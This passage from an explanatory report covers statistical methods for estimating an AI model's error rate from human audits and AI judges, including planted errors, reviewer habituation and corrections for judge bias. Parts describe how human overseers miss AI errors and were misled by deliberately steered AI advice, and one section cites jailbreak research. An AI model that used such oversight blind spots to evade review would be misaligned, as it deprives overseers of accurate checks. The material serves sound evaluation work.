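The corrected error rate depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity, because nearly all of the assistant's answers are correct. If the operator thinks the specificity is 98.5% when it is really 99%, the corrected rate falls from 2% to 1.4%. Mistaking a sensitivity of 80% for 90% lowers it only to 1.8%. The formula gives a negative rate when auditors mark fewer answers as wrong than the assumed false alarm rate would produce if every answer were correct.

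The correction also widens the interval. With a sample of 2,000 answers, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points if the auditors made no mistakes. If they have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and the operator knows both numbers exactly, the margin after correction is 0.9 points. It grows to about 1.4 points if the operator has to estimate the specificity by testing the auditors on 500 answers known to be correct.

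### Why high agreement means little

A common way to check auditors is to give two of them the same answers and count how often they agree. Suppose two auditors, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, independently check the same 10,000 answers. They would agree on 97.4% of them. Two people who each marked a random 2% as wrong without reading anything would agree almost as often, on 96.1%, because both would pass nearly everything.

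Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement expected if each auditor had assigned their own number of "wrong" verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two auditors, a is 97.42% and c is 94.97%, so kappa is 0.49.

Kappa also changes with the error rate. If 30% of the answers were wrong, the same two auditors would agree on fewer answers (89%), but their kappa would rise to 0.70. A team that audits a bad system can therefore have a higher kappa than an equally skilled team that audits a good one. Some researchers use a different statistic, AC1. Wang and colleagues, for example, use it to compare language models with human reviewers of medical studies. AC1 doesn't help when errors are rare, because the two people who marked answers at random would score 0.96.

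A simple count is more informative. Between them, the two auditors marked 387 of the 10,000 answers as wrong, but they both marked only 129 of those. So they disagreed about two-thirds of the answers that either marked wrong. None of these measures shows who was right, and two auditors who miss the same error count as agreeing about it.

### Second readers, adjudicators and panels

In double review with adjudication, two auditors judge each answer separately, and a third settles any disagreements. The table compares this procedure with three others on 10,000 of the assistant's answers, 200 of which are wrong. Every auditor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and their mistakes are independent.

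| Procedure | Readings | Errors caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 10,000 | 160 | 98 | 2.58% |
| A second auditor rereads only the marked answers and must confirm each one | 10,258 | 128 | 1 | 1.29% |
| Two auditors, with a third for disagreements | 20,258 | 179 | 3 | 1.82% |
| Majority vote of five auditors | 50,000 | 188 | 0 | 1.89% |

Audits underestimate the error rate most when a second auditor rereads only the answers that the first marked as errors. This takes little work and looks careful, but the second auditor removes some real errors along with the false alarms, and never sees the errors that the first one missed. Having two auditors review every answer in the sample and then adjudicating their disagreements takes about twice as much work and gets much closer to the true rate.

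Real auditors' mistakes are correlated, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. If all the auditors miss the same 40 subtle errors, adjudication and the panel of five both give an error rate of about 1.6%. More auditors of the same kind won't find those errors, but a specialist might, or an auditor who looks up each claim instead of relying on memory.

When auditors find few errors, reversing a single verdict can greatly change the measured rate, as happened in a hospital trial at Stanford. Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 AI-drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They reported omissions in 25% of the drafts, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%, but rated about 88% as having no potential for harm. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. Two independent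 investigators then decided that it posed no risk, which lowered the observed rate of moderate harm from 1% to zero. Because only that rating was adjudicated, the review could lower the rate but not raise it. Even if the 100 drafts were a random sample and the physicians missed nothing, by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3%.

Competent auditors sometimes disagree because the question has no settled answer. One doctor may think that the assistant should have told a user with back pain to see a physician, while another thinks that rest was reasonable advice. The operator can find such cases by having auditors judge the same response again a few weeks later. If an auditor contradicts her earlier verdict, she was probably careless or unsure. If two auditors both repeat their verdicts and still disagree, they are applying different standards.

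When auditors disagree about whether an answer is wrong, a clearer rule may settle the matter. If it doesn't, forcing a verdict hides the disagreement. The operator could instead report, for example, that all five members of a panel judged 1.5% of answers wrong and that the panel split over another 1%. Panel members should vote before they discuss a case, because a confident colleague may sway the others.

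### People miss more errors when errors are rare

An auditor's sensitivity can depend on how common errors are. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects in a simulated baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This low-prevalence effect occurs because people give up sooner when they rarely find anything and become less willing to say that they have seen a target. False alarms tend to fall as misses rise.

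Later experiments gave conflicting results on how general the effect is. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that it largely disappeared when people could take back their last response, so some misses came from pressing the wrong key. Wolfe's group then found that the option to correct didn't help with harder searches. The best evidence from real work is a 2013 study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, who added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer.

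A training test full of errors overstates the share of errors that auditors will catch in a real audit, where errors are rarer. Suppose half the answers in the test are wrong, and auditors catch 93% of the errors and wrongly flag 2% of the correct answers. In the real audit, where 2% of answers are wrong, they catch only 70% of the errors and wrongly flag 0.5% of the correct answers, so they report an error rate of 1.89%. If the operator corrects that figure using the test results, it subtracts two percentage points for false alarms and gets a negative error rate.

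It is unclear whether the effect is as strong for AI text and code. Papers on AI oversight, such as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), cite the 2005 experiment, but reading an argument is a different task from spotting a wrench in a picture. A direct test would give reviewers the same AI outputs in queues with different shares of errors. The available studies are less direct, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence it uses on human oversight predates AI agents that work on long tasks.

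The closest evidence comes from software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. This fits the idea that reviewers stop looking closely, but the agents' code may also have improved. The median size of the changes stayed flat, so smaller changes don't explain the result, but size is a poor measure of quality.

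Expectations also affect what reviewers look for. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) used different criteria for code labelled as written by a language model. One test manager expected fewer logical errors in such code and gave it little attention unless they had spare time. A reviewer with that habit would have low sensitivity to the errors they think are rare.

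### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to place known errors in the auditors' normal queue and count how many they catch. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage.

The operator prepares wrong answers that look like ordinary output and mixes them with real answers in the audit queue. It can tell auditors that some answers are planted, but not which ones. It leaves the planted answers out of the error rate and never sends them to users. Planted answers should also be rare, since too many would make auditors more alert than usual. An operator that audits 2,000 answers a month could plant 20 a month for five months, which would raise the share of wrong answers in the queue from 2% to about 3%.

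If auditors catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for their sensitivity is 71% to 87%. With a specificity of 99%, the corrected error rate falls only from about 2.3% to 1.8% across that range. Planted errors can't be used to measure specificity, so the operator also needs to mix in answers that it has thoroughly verified as correct. It needs about 1,500 of these to estimate a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage point.

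Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so this method can overestimate how many real errors auditors catch. Changing a date or reversing a "not" puts an isolated mistake in an otherwise sound answer, while the assistant's own mistakes tend to fit the text around them. For example, if 2% of answers are wrong and auditors catch 50% of real errors with 99% specificity, they will report an error rate of 1.98%. If they catch 80% of planted errors, the correction will use that figure and lower the estimate to 1.24%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 1.98%. At 10 million answers a month, the operator would underestimate the number of wrong answers by about 76,000 a month.

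Programmers describe a similar difficulty with real AI code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of what practitioners write about the subject, reports that polished AI code is harder to review and that reviewers approve it faster because they pay less attention. These opinions don't measure how often reviewers miss errors, but they suggest that a crude planted bug would be a poor stand-in for a real AI error.

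Planted errors can also be very hard to find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automatically inserted errors into scientific papers, and GPT-5, the best language model tested, located 39.1% of the errors within ten guesses. In a preprint that Hudes describes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, researchers gave 225 physicians written cases with AI advice, and deliberately steered some of the advice towards a harmful choice. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. Physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the advice was steered, compared with 2.0% when it was sound.

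The best planted errors are probably real ones from earlier audits, especially those that one auditor missed and another caught. Errors from user complaints are less suitable, because users tend to report the obvious ones. This approach is still limited, because the operator can only reuse errors that somebody found.

### Planted faults in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each paper contained nine major and five minor methodological errors, all planted. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

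In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California published a preprint that repeated the test with 15 language models. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the faults in the 2008 papers, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. The weakest model found more than half. The models might have memorised the old papers, so the researchers also planted faults in 58 trials published in 2026 and cut off the models' internet access. The best model found 99% of these new faults.

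*Large language models outdid people at detecting methodological errors in clinical studies* (Gomenyuk, 2026), a Russian news article, reports that two other language models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told who had written them. Anthropic makes both markers and the winning model. The fixed key leaves little room for favouritism, but a check by human markers would be useful.

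The main objection to this comparison is that nobody asked the reviewers of 2008 to list every fault. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can reject the paper and stop. In an earlier BMJ experiment with eight planted errors, according to a letter in Times Higher Education, one reviewer told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. Nihar Shah, one of the researchers behind *FLAWS*, called the comparison a little unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. The models can also draw on reporting guidelines that were not yet in general use in 2008.

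The objection explains only part of the gap. Reviewers who did not reject the papers had no such reason to stop, yet Schroter and colleagues found that they detected fewer errors than reviewers who did. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject the papers noticed that the randomisation was biased, a serious fault in a trial.

More specific instructions help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial took a short online course and then used a tool to check a paper item by item. On average, they correctly judged 6.39 of nine aspects of the paper's reporting, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. Auditors of AI answers would probably also benefit from a list of things to check.

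The 27% is the share of faults that reviewers noticed, not the share of faulty papers they identified, so it can't serve as the sensitivity of an audit. If a reviewer has an independent 29% chance of noticing each of nine major faults in a paper, she has a 95% chance of noticing at least one and correctly marking the paper as faulty. If an answer from the assistant contains only one error, and it is equally hard to notice, she has a 29% chance of catching it. Stopping after the first error makes the measured error rate per claim too low but doesn't affect the rate per answer.

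The models also reported faults in 14% to 29% of the control cases, where the researchers had planted none. A checker with a sensitivity of 96% and false alarms on 14% of correct answers would report an error rate of 15.6% for the assistant. Some of the faults reported in the control cases may have been real, though. The models also flagged unaltered papers from leading medical journals, most often for conclusions that the results didn't support.

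### When the human verdict is the reference label

An operator that treats human verdicts as the truth will count a better checker's extra findings as false alarms. Suppose auditors catch 160 of 200 wrong answers and raise no false alarms. An AI judge marks 190 answers as wrong, all of them correctly, including 38 that the auditors missed. The operator would count those 38, or 20% of the judge's findings, as false alarms. Using human labels as the truth can therefore distort estimates of an AI judge's sensitivity and specificity.

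Error rates measured by human auditors may be too low because auditors miss errors. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 95,582 radiology reports in which human annotators found text errors in 4.6% of the reports. On a separate set of difficult cases, radiologists found and correctly classified only 45% to 67% of the errors. If the annotators had been no better, and had raised no false alarms, the true share of reports with errors would be between 7% and 10%. The annotators may well have been more careful than that, but the AI model's reported sensitivity of 99% was measured against their verdicts, so errors they missed don't lower it.

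King and Worthington (2026) claim in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews of academic articles are now better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But a better review can still reach the wrong verdict, so if an AI reference replaced the human one, its errors would have to be measured too.

Evidence that doesn't depend on who reads the answer, such as a source document, a calculation or a program that either runs or fails, is a firmer reference than an auditor's judgment. People are also more reliable when they check a specific claimed error than when they search for one. Shen and colleagues (2026) had a language model flag possible errors in emergency radiology reports during real use, and 117 of its roughly 207 flags were correct. Counting every flag as an error would have overstated the number of errors the model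 found by more than three-quarters.

An operator can therefore have an expert look up the facts for every answer on which the auditors and an AI judge disagree. The expert should not know which verdict came from the AI judge, because the 225 physicians readily followed bad advice. She won't see errors that both the auditors and the judge missed, so she should also check a random sample of the answers that both passed.

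## Combining an AI judge with a human audit

Experts can check a few hundred disputed answers a month, while an AI judge can mark 100,000 overnight. An operator can use both by having the judge mark a large random sample and people label a small random part of it. The human labels show how far off the judge's verdicts are on average, and the operator uses that to correct the judge's total.

Suppose the assistant's operator draws 102,000 answers at random from the month's log. The judge marks all of them, and auditors label a random 2,000 without seeing its verdicts, leaving 100,000 that only the judge has marked. The method treats the human labels as correct, so the corrected estimate will leave out any errors the auditors miss.

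### Why the judge's own rate misleads

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. When 2% of answers are wrong, it correctly flags 1.8% of all answers as wrong and incorrectly flags another 2.94%, so the measured error rate is 4.74%. The 95% interval is only 4.6% to 4.9%, because the judge has checked so many answers. The operator would report about 474,000 wrong answers a month instead of 200,000, and the narrow interval would make the number look reliable.

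The judge's rate also understates improvements. If engineers halve the true error rate to 1%, the judge's rate falls only from 4.74% to 3.87%, because most of the answers it marks as wrong are correct.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows when a judge's rate is too high and when it is too low. In terms of error rates, the judge's two types of mistake cancel out when the true rate is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), where Se is the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. For the assistant's judge, this is 23%, so the judge's rate is too high when the true rate is below 23% and too low when it is above.

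*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper. The judge had an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%, so its false positives and false negatives cancel when the true match rate is about 20%. The uncorrected match rate for pairs of AI reviewers was about 20%, and correcting it changed the result by less than one percentage point. Pairs that included a human reviewer had uncorrected rates of 5% to 8%, and the same formula would reduce a rate of 5% to about 2%.

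A judge's mistakes can also distort a comparison of two systems, because its error rates can differ between them. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes longer answers but still gets 2% of them wrong, and the judge's specificity on them is 96.5% instead of 97%. The error rate based on the judge's verdicts rises from 4.74% to 5.23%. With 100,000 answers from each version, that difference is about 2.5 times its 95% margin of error, so a significance test would wrongly indicate that the new version is worse. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns researchers never to run such tests on raw judge scores. High agreement between the judge and humans doesn't prevent false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with numeric scores, the risk of one peaked, for many measures of agreement, when the two agreed almost perfectly.

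### Two ways to correct the judge's total

On average, the 2,000 answers with both kinds of label will look like this:

| | Auditors: wrong | Auditors: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Judge: right | 4 | 1,901 | 1,905 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Lee and colleagues apply Rogan and Gladen's correction, which inverts the equation for the reported rate, to q, the share of answers that the judge marks as wrong. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from the human labels. Here the sensitivity is 36/40 = 90% and the specificity is 1,901/1,960 = 97%, so the corrected rate p is (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 2%. (Their paper swaps the two terms, because it measures the share of correct answers instead of wrong ones.)

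The interval has to allow for uncertainty in all three inputs. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²Sp(1 − Sp)/c + p²Se(1 − Se)/w] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of answers that only the judge marked, and c and w are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the auditors found. In the example, the specificity term accounts for 91% of the variance, the sensitivity term for 6% and the judge's large sample for 3%.

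Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Score each "wrong" verdict as 1 and each "right" verdict as 0. The correction subtracts the average difference between the judge's and the auditors' scores from the judge's rate:

p = q − (mean of judge's score − auditor's score)

The judge wrongly marked 59 of the 2,000 answers as errors and missed 4 errors, so the average difference is 55/2,000 = 2.75%. Subtracting that from 4.74% gives about 2%, as before.

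Both methods therefore remove the bias, but 2,000 random answers contain only about 40 errors, so the judge's sensitivity remains poorly known. If it catches 36 of the 40, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 77% to 96%. Across that range, the estimate of the overall error rate changes only from about 2.4% to 1.9%. This uncertainty matters more if the operator wants to know how many errors the judge misses, or how well it does on a single topic with perhaps two errors in the sample.

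Adding known errors to the labelled set would improve the estimate of sensitivity but hardly improve the estimate of the overall error rate. Lee and colleagues show how to divide a fixed number of labels between right and wrong answers, starting with a pilot of about ten of each. For the assistant, the best division of 2,000 labels would be about 70 wrong answers and 1,930 right ones, which would narrow the interval by less than 1% compared with a random sample. Using 1,000 of each would widen it by about a third, because there would be too few right answers to measure specificity well.

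### When the judge makes the estimate less precise

The human labels alone also give an unbiased estimate of the error rate. The 40 errors in 2,000 answers give a rate of 2%, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. The judge is worth using only if it lowers that standard error. In the example, adding 100,000 judged answers with plain PPI raises it to 0.40 points.

This happens because the human audit counts 40 errors, while the correction counts 63 disagreements between the auditors and the judge. The random error of a count grows with its square root, so the larger count has more random error. If the judge's specificity were 99.5%, there would be only about 14 disagreements and the standard error would fall to 0.19 percentage points. A human audit alone would need about 5,300 labels to match that. For a judge with 90% sensitivity, the two methods break even at a specificity of a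 little over 98%.

One formula covers both corrections and the human audit:

p = h + λ(q − qₕ)

Here h is the error rate that the auditors found in their 2,000 answers, qₕ is the error rate that the judge found in those answers, and q is the rate it found in the other 100,000. The weight λ determines how much a difference between q and qₕ changes the estimate. With λ = 0, the operator ignores the judge. The formula is plain PPI when λ = 1, and it is the inverted equation when λ = 1 / (Se + Sp − 1).

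Tuned PPI, or PPI++, chooses the weight that gives the smallest variance. Suppose that, by chance, the judge marks 5.24% of the answers in the auditors' sample but only 4.74% of the rest. The auditors' sample then probably contains too many errors, and h should come down. Plain PPI lowers it by the full 0.5 points. But only 38% of the answers the judge marks are really wrong, and 0.2% of those it passes are wrong too, so each extra mark represents about 0.38 extra errors. Tuned PPI therefore uses a weight of 0.37 and lowers h by about 0.19 points. The weight is slightly less than 0.38 because the judge's sample is also finite. If the judge is no better than chance, the best weight is zero and the result is the same as that of an ordinary human audit.

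| Method | Weight at 97% specificity | Standard error at 97% | Standard error at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human audit alone | 0 | 0.31 points | 0.31 points |
| Inverted equation | 1.15 | 0.45 points | 0.21 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 0.40 points | 0.19 points |
| Tuned PPI | 0.37 | 0.26 points | 0.17 points |

At 97% specificity, tuned PPI is as precise as a human audit of about 2,950 answers. Having the judge mark all 10 million answers would add little precision, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 2,000 human labels.

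Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, tuned PPI is more precise than plain PPI, which is more precise than the inverted equation unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of all the answers. In their simulations, tuned PPI typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. With a very poor judge (60% sensitivity and 60% specificity), the inverted equation gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI.

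They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two AI responses. Using human votes on 10% of the comparisons, tuned PPI gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for the inverted equation. But each pair of models had only 41 to 49 labelled comparisons, and a textbook interval from those labels alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the AI judges seem to have been too weak to add anything.

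Lee and colleagues reach a similar verdict on Chatbot Arena. They calculate how good a judge must be for the inverted equation to beat human labels alone, assuming the judge marks an unlimited number of answers. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half the answers are wrong, and at least 98% when 2% are wrong. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The votes there partly reflect taste, so some of the judges' "mistakes" may be reasonable disagreements. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the older GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

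Tuned PPI has a problem when there are few human labels, because the operator must estimate the best weight from the same small sample. Arawjo's software adjusts for this and requires at least 15 labels. That minimum is far too low for the assistant, because 15 random answers have a 74% chance of containing no errors. Arawjo also suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The assistant's judge has a squared correlation of 0.33 at 97% specificity and 0.70 at 99.5%.

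### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

Another approach is maximum likelihood, which finds the values of p, Se and Sp that make the observed counts most probable. For the assistant, they are the values that maximise

36 ln(p·Se) + 4 ln(p(1 − Se)) + 59 ln((1 − p)(1 − Sp)) + 1,901 ln((1 − p)Sp) + 4,740 ln q + 95,260 ln(1 − q)

where q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp). The first four terms come from the answers with both kinds of label, and the last two from the answers that only the judge marked. Chen and colleagues show that, in large samples, this method is as precise as tuned PPI.

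In small samples, the estimates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate to ranges that the human labels support. These ranges are 75% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 75% probability if every value was equally likely beforehand. For the assistant's judge, the range is about 82% to 94% for sensitivity and about 2.6% to 3.5% for the false alarm rate. The software improves the estimates in small steps and moves any value that leaves its range back to the nearest limit.

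The limits reduce random error but can introduce bias, because the true sensitivity will sometimes lie outside its limits. Narrower limits reduce random error further but increase the risk of bias. In tests on synthetic and real data, this constrained method lowered the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers as one group. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and sets separate limits for each group lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both gains were largest when there were few human labels.

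If all the error were random, those best cases would equal the gain from having about 10% and 40% more human labels. In the assistant's example, the estimates already lie well inside the limits, so the limits have no effect. The limits also add no new evidence about the judge, because they come from the same labels as the rest of the calculation. An operator that has tested its judge on several hundred known errors could add new evidence by setting the limits from that test instead.

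### Two audits of AI judges

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts designed to get models past their safety training. They used an AI judge called WildGuard to classify whether each response was a refusal. To test it, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from 15 models without seeing its verdicts. They took 40% of these responses from cases where WildGuard and a second AI judge disagreed, and later weighted each labelled response by the number of responses it represented.

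WildGuard's weighted accuracy was 88.0% and its kappa was 0.517, both below the researchers' predictions of at least 90% and 0.8. The two results may describe different mixtures of cases. The kappas in the researchers' comparison of their audits are unweighted, and if the 0.517 is too, it describes a sample with far more disputed cases than usual. Unweighted accuracy was 75.8%.

When estimating a rate, the direction of a judge's mistakes matters more than its accuracy. In a second audit, the researchers labelled 400 responses from 150 models to the two kinds of prompt on which WildGuard was weakest. WildGuard classified 54.9% of the responses as non-refusals, while the human labellers classified 29.7% that way. It caught 97.7% of the non-refusals identified by people, but people agreed with only 52.8% of its non-refusal labels. Its weighted accuracy was still about 80%, even though it counted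 almost twice as many non-refusals as people did.

In 27 of the 28 cases where one researcher chose "refusal" and the other chose "harmless compliance", the same researcher chose "refusal". They settled these cases by discussion. Correcting the judge's total with human labels preserves any bias in the final labels, because the correction moves the total towards whatever the auditors count as wrong.

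The second audit, *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026), examined a judge already in use at a company. The company's software generated questions about a table of telecom customers and wrote database queries in SQL to answer them. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, then decided whether each query faithfully answered its question. Analysts noticed that it kept rejecting good queries for reasons that proved wrong when checked.

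Two of the researchers labelled 234 questions, most of which the judge had flagged. The judge had wrongly flagged 148 of the 192 correct queries (77.1%), and its kappa was 0.04, barely better than chance. On a separate random sample of 200 questions, its kappa was 0.42. This second figure is closer to the judge's everyday performance, because the first sample consisted mostly of cases where the judge was most likely to be wrong.

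About two-thirds of the false alarms came from one column in the table, which contains codes for customers' income, including "E" and "z" for "other" and "not provided". When these codes appeared in a preview of the results, the judge treated only A to D as valid and rejected the query for including the others. Removing the preview reduced the share of correct queries the judge flagged from 77% to 7%, but the share of faulty queries it missed rose from 14% to 60%. The three other prompts the researchers tried had the same kind of side effect. An operator that changes a judge's prompt therefore has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity again.

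Replacing the judge worked better. The open model Qwen3.6-27B had a kappa of 0.72 on the difficult set and 0.94 on the random one, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7, and cost roughly 1/300 as much per call. Combining the old judge with a better one was worse than using the better one alone. The two gave different verdicts on 154 cases, and the better judge was right in 142 of them. Three good judges reached a kappa of 0.79, but only on the 90% of cases where all three gave the same verdict. An operator could send the other 10% to people but would still have to count them in the error rate, since they are probably the cases with the most mistakes.

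Choosing answers for human review by the judge's verdict causes verification bias unless the operator weights the results. With weights, as in any stratified sample, this selection makes the estimate more precise. If the auditors label 690 answers the judge marked and 1,310 it passed, the standard error for the overall rate is about 0.15 points, compared with 0.26 for tuned PPI with randomly chosen labels. The 0.15 figure is approximate because only about three of the 1,310 passed answers would be wrong.

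### When the month, the topic or the model changes

Reusing last month's human labels saves money, but it can bias the estimate if the error rate has changed. Suppose the operator measures its judge in March, when 2% of answers are wrong, and the error rate rises to 5% in April. The judge still marks the same shares of right and wrong answers as errors, so it marks 7.35% of April's answers. With March's labels, the inverted equation gives 5% and plain PPI gives 4.6%. Tuned PPI, the most precise method with fresh labels, gives only 3.0% because it puts most of its weight on the error rate that people found in March. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that, of the corrections they compared, only the inverted equation stayed unbiased when the error rate changed between the labelled and the judged answers.

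Chang and colleagues used a simpler correction, which multiplies the judge's rate by its precision, the share of its marks that people confirm. Precision also depends on the error rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the assistant's judge has a precision of 38% when 2% of answers are wrong and 61% when 5% are. For one set of jailbreak prompts, the researchers' correction factor was 0.602 in the first audit and 0.484 in the second. If the judge's rate were 50%, the corrected rate would be 30% with the first factor and 24% with the second. The factor may have changed partly by chance, and the second audit also covered many more models.

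The inverted equation works with old labels only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and a change in topics can alter both. Suppose the judge's specificity is 98% on routine questions and 87% on hard ones, which averages 97% for the assistant's usual traffic. If hard questions rise from 10% to 20% of traffic, the true error rate becomes 3%, but the inverted equation with the old figures gives 4.1%. The operator would overstate the number of wrong answers by about 110,000 a month, even though neither the assistant nor the judge had changed. The operator could avoid this by correcting the error rate for each topic separately, then weighting each corrected rate by the topic's current share of traffic.

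A change of model is harder to handle, because a judge may recognise one model's mistakes more easily than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judges had a J of 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers, but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's.

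Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the judges' raw verdicts put Qwen ahead by 12 to 13 points. Applying one shared correction to both models increased Qwen's false lead to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. Because the inverted equation divides by J, a small mismatch between the models produces a large error when J is low. Tuned PPI, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 to 15 points, about three times the true difference.

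On mathematics questions, the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero, although the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Checking J did not reveal the problem, because the difference in J between the models was not statistically significant for either judge. Tuned PPI with separate labels was within about a point of the truth. Fiedler therefore treats J and its difference between models as warning signs, and recommends weaker claims when either looks bad.

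For the assistant, the safest routine is to label a fresh random sample every month and for every new version. Even 500 labels would reveal a large change in specificity. About 490 of the answers would be correct, and the judge should wrongly mark about 15 of those as errors if its specificity is still 97%, or about 29 if it has fallen to 94%. But the sample would contain only about ten errors. If the judge's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 70%, it would catch seven of them instead of nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

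To check the judge's sensitivity, the operator can collect confirmed errors from the new version of the system and run the judge on all of them. If the judge marks each answer separately, the share of errors in the batch won't affect its marking, so the operator can test it on several hundred errors at once. Errors from the old version are less useful because the new one may make different mistakes. Fiedler notes that if only the judge changes, the operator can run the new judge on answers that people have already labelled, without paying for new labels.

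## Failures too rare for an ordinary sample

A few thousand random labels a month are enough to track an error rate of 2%, but they are almost useless for a failure that occurs in one answer per million. At ten million answers a month, the assistant would produce ten of these failures, and each might be advice that could kill someone. A random sample of 2,000 answers has a 0.2% chance of containing one. In nearly every month, the auditors would find none and estimate the rate as zero. If they did find one, it would be 0.05% of the sample, and they would estimate 5,000 failures a month instead of ten.

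The equation behind the rule of three also gives the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If one answer in a million is a failure, that number is about 3 million. At five minutes per answer, reviewing them would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. The same arithmetic limits deployment simulation, in which a developer replays past conversations with a new model.

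Estimating the rate takes even more answers. For a margin of error of 20% of the rate, auditors need to find (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures, however rare failures are. At one failure per million answers, they would have to read about 96 million answers, which is nearly ten months of the assistant's output.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

Road deaths are a similarly rare failure. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States.

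| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| show with no failures that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show that cars are better than humans, if they are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

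All figures are for 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety before release by test-driving alone.

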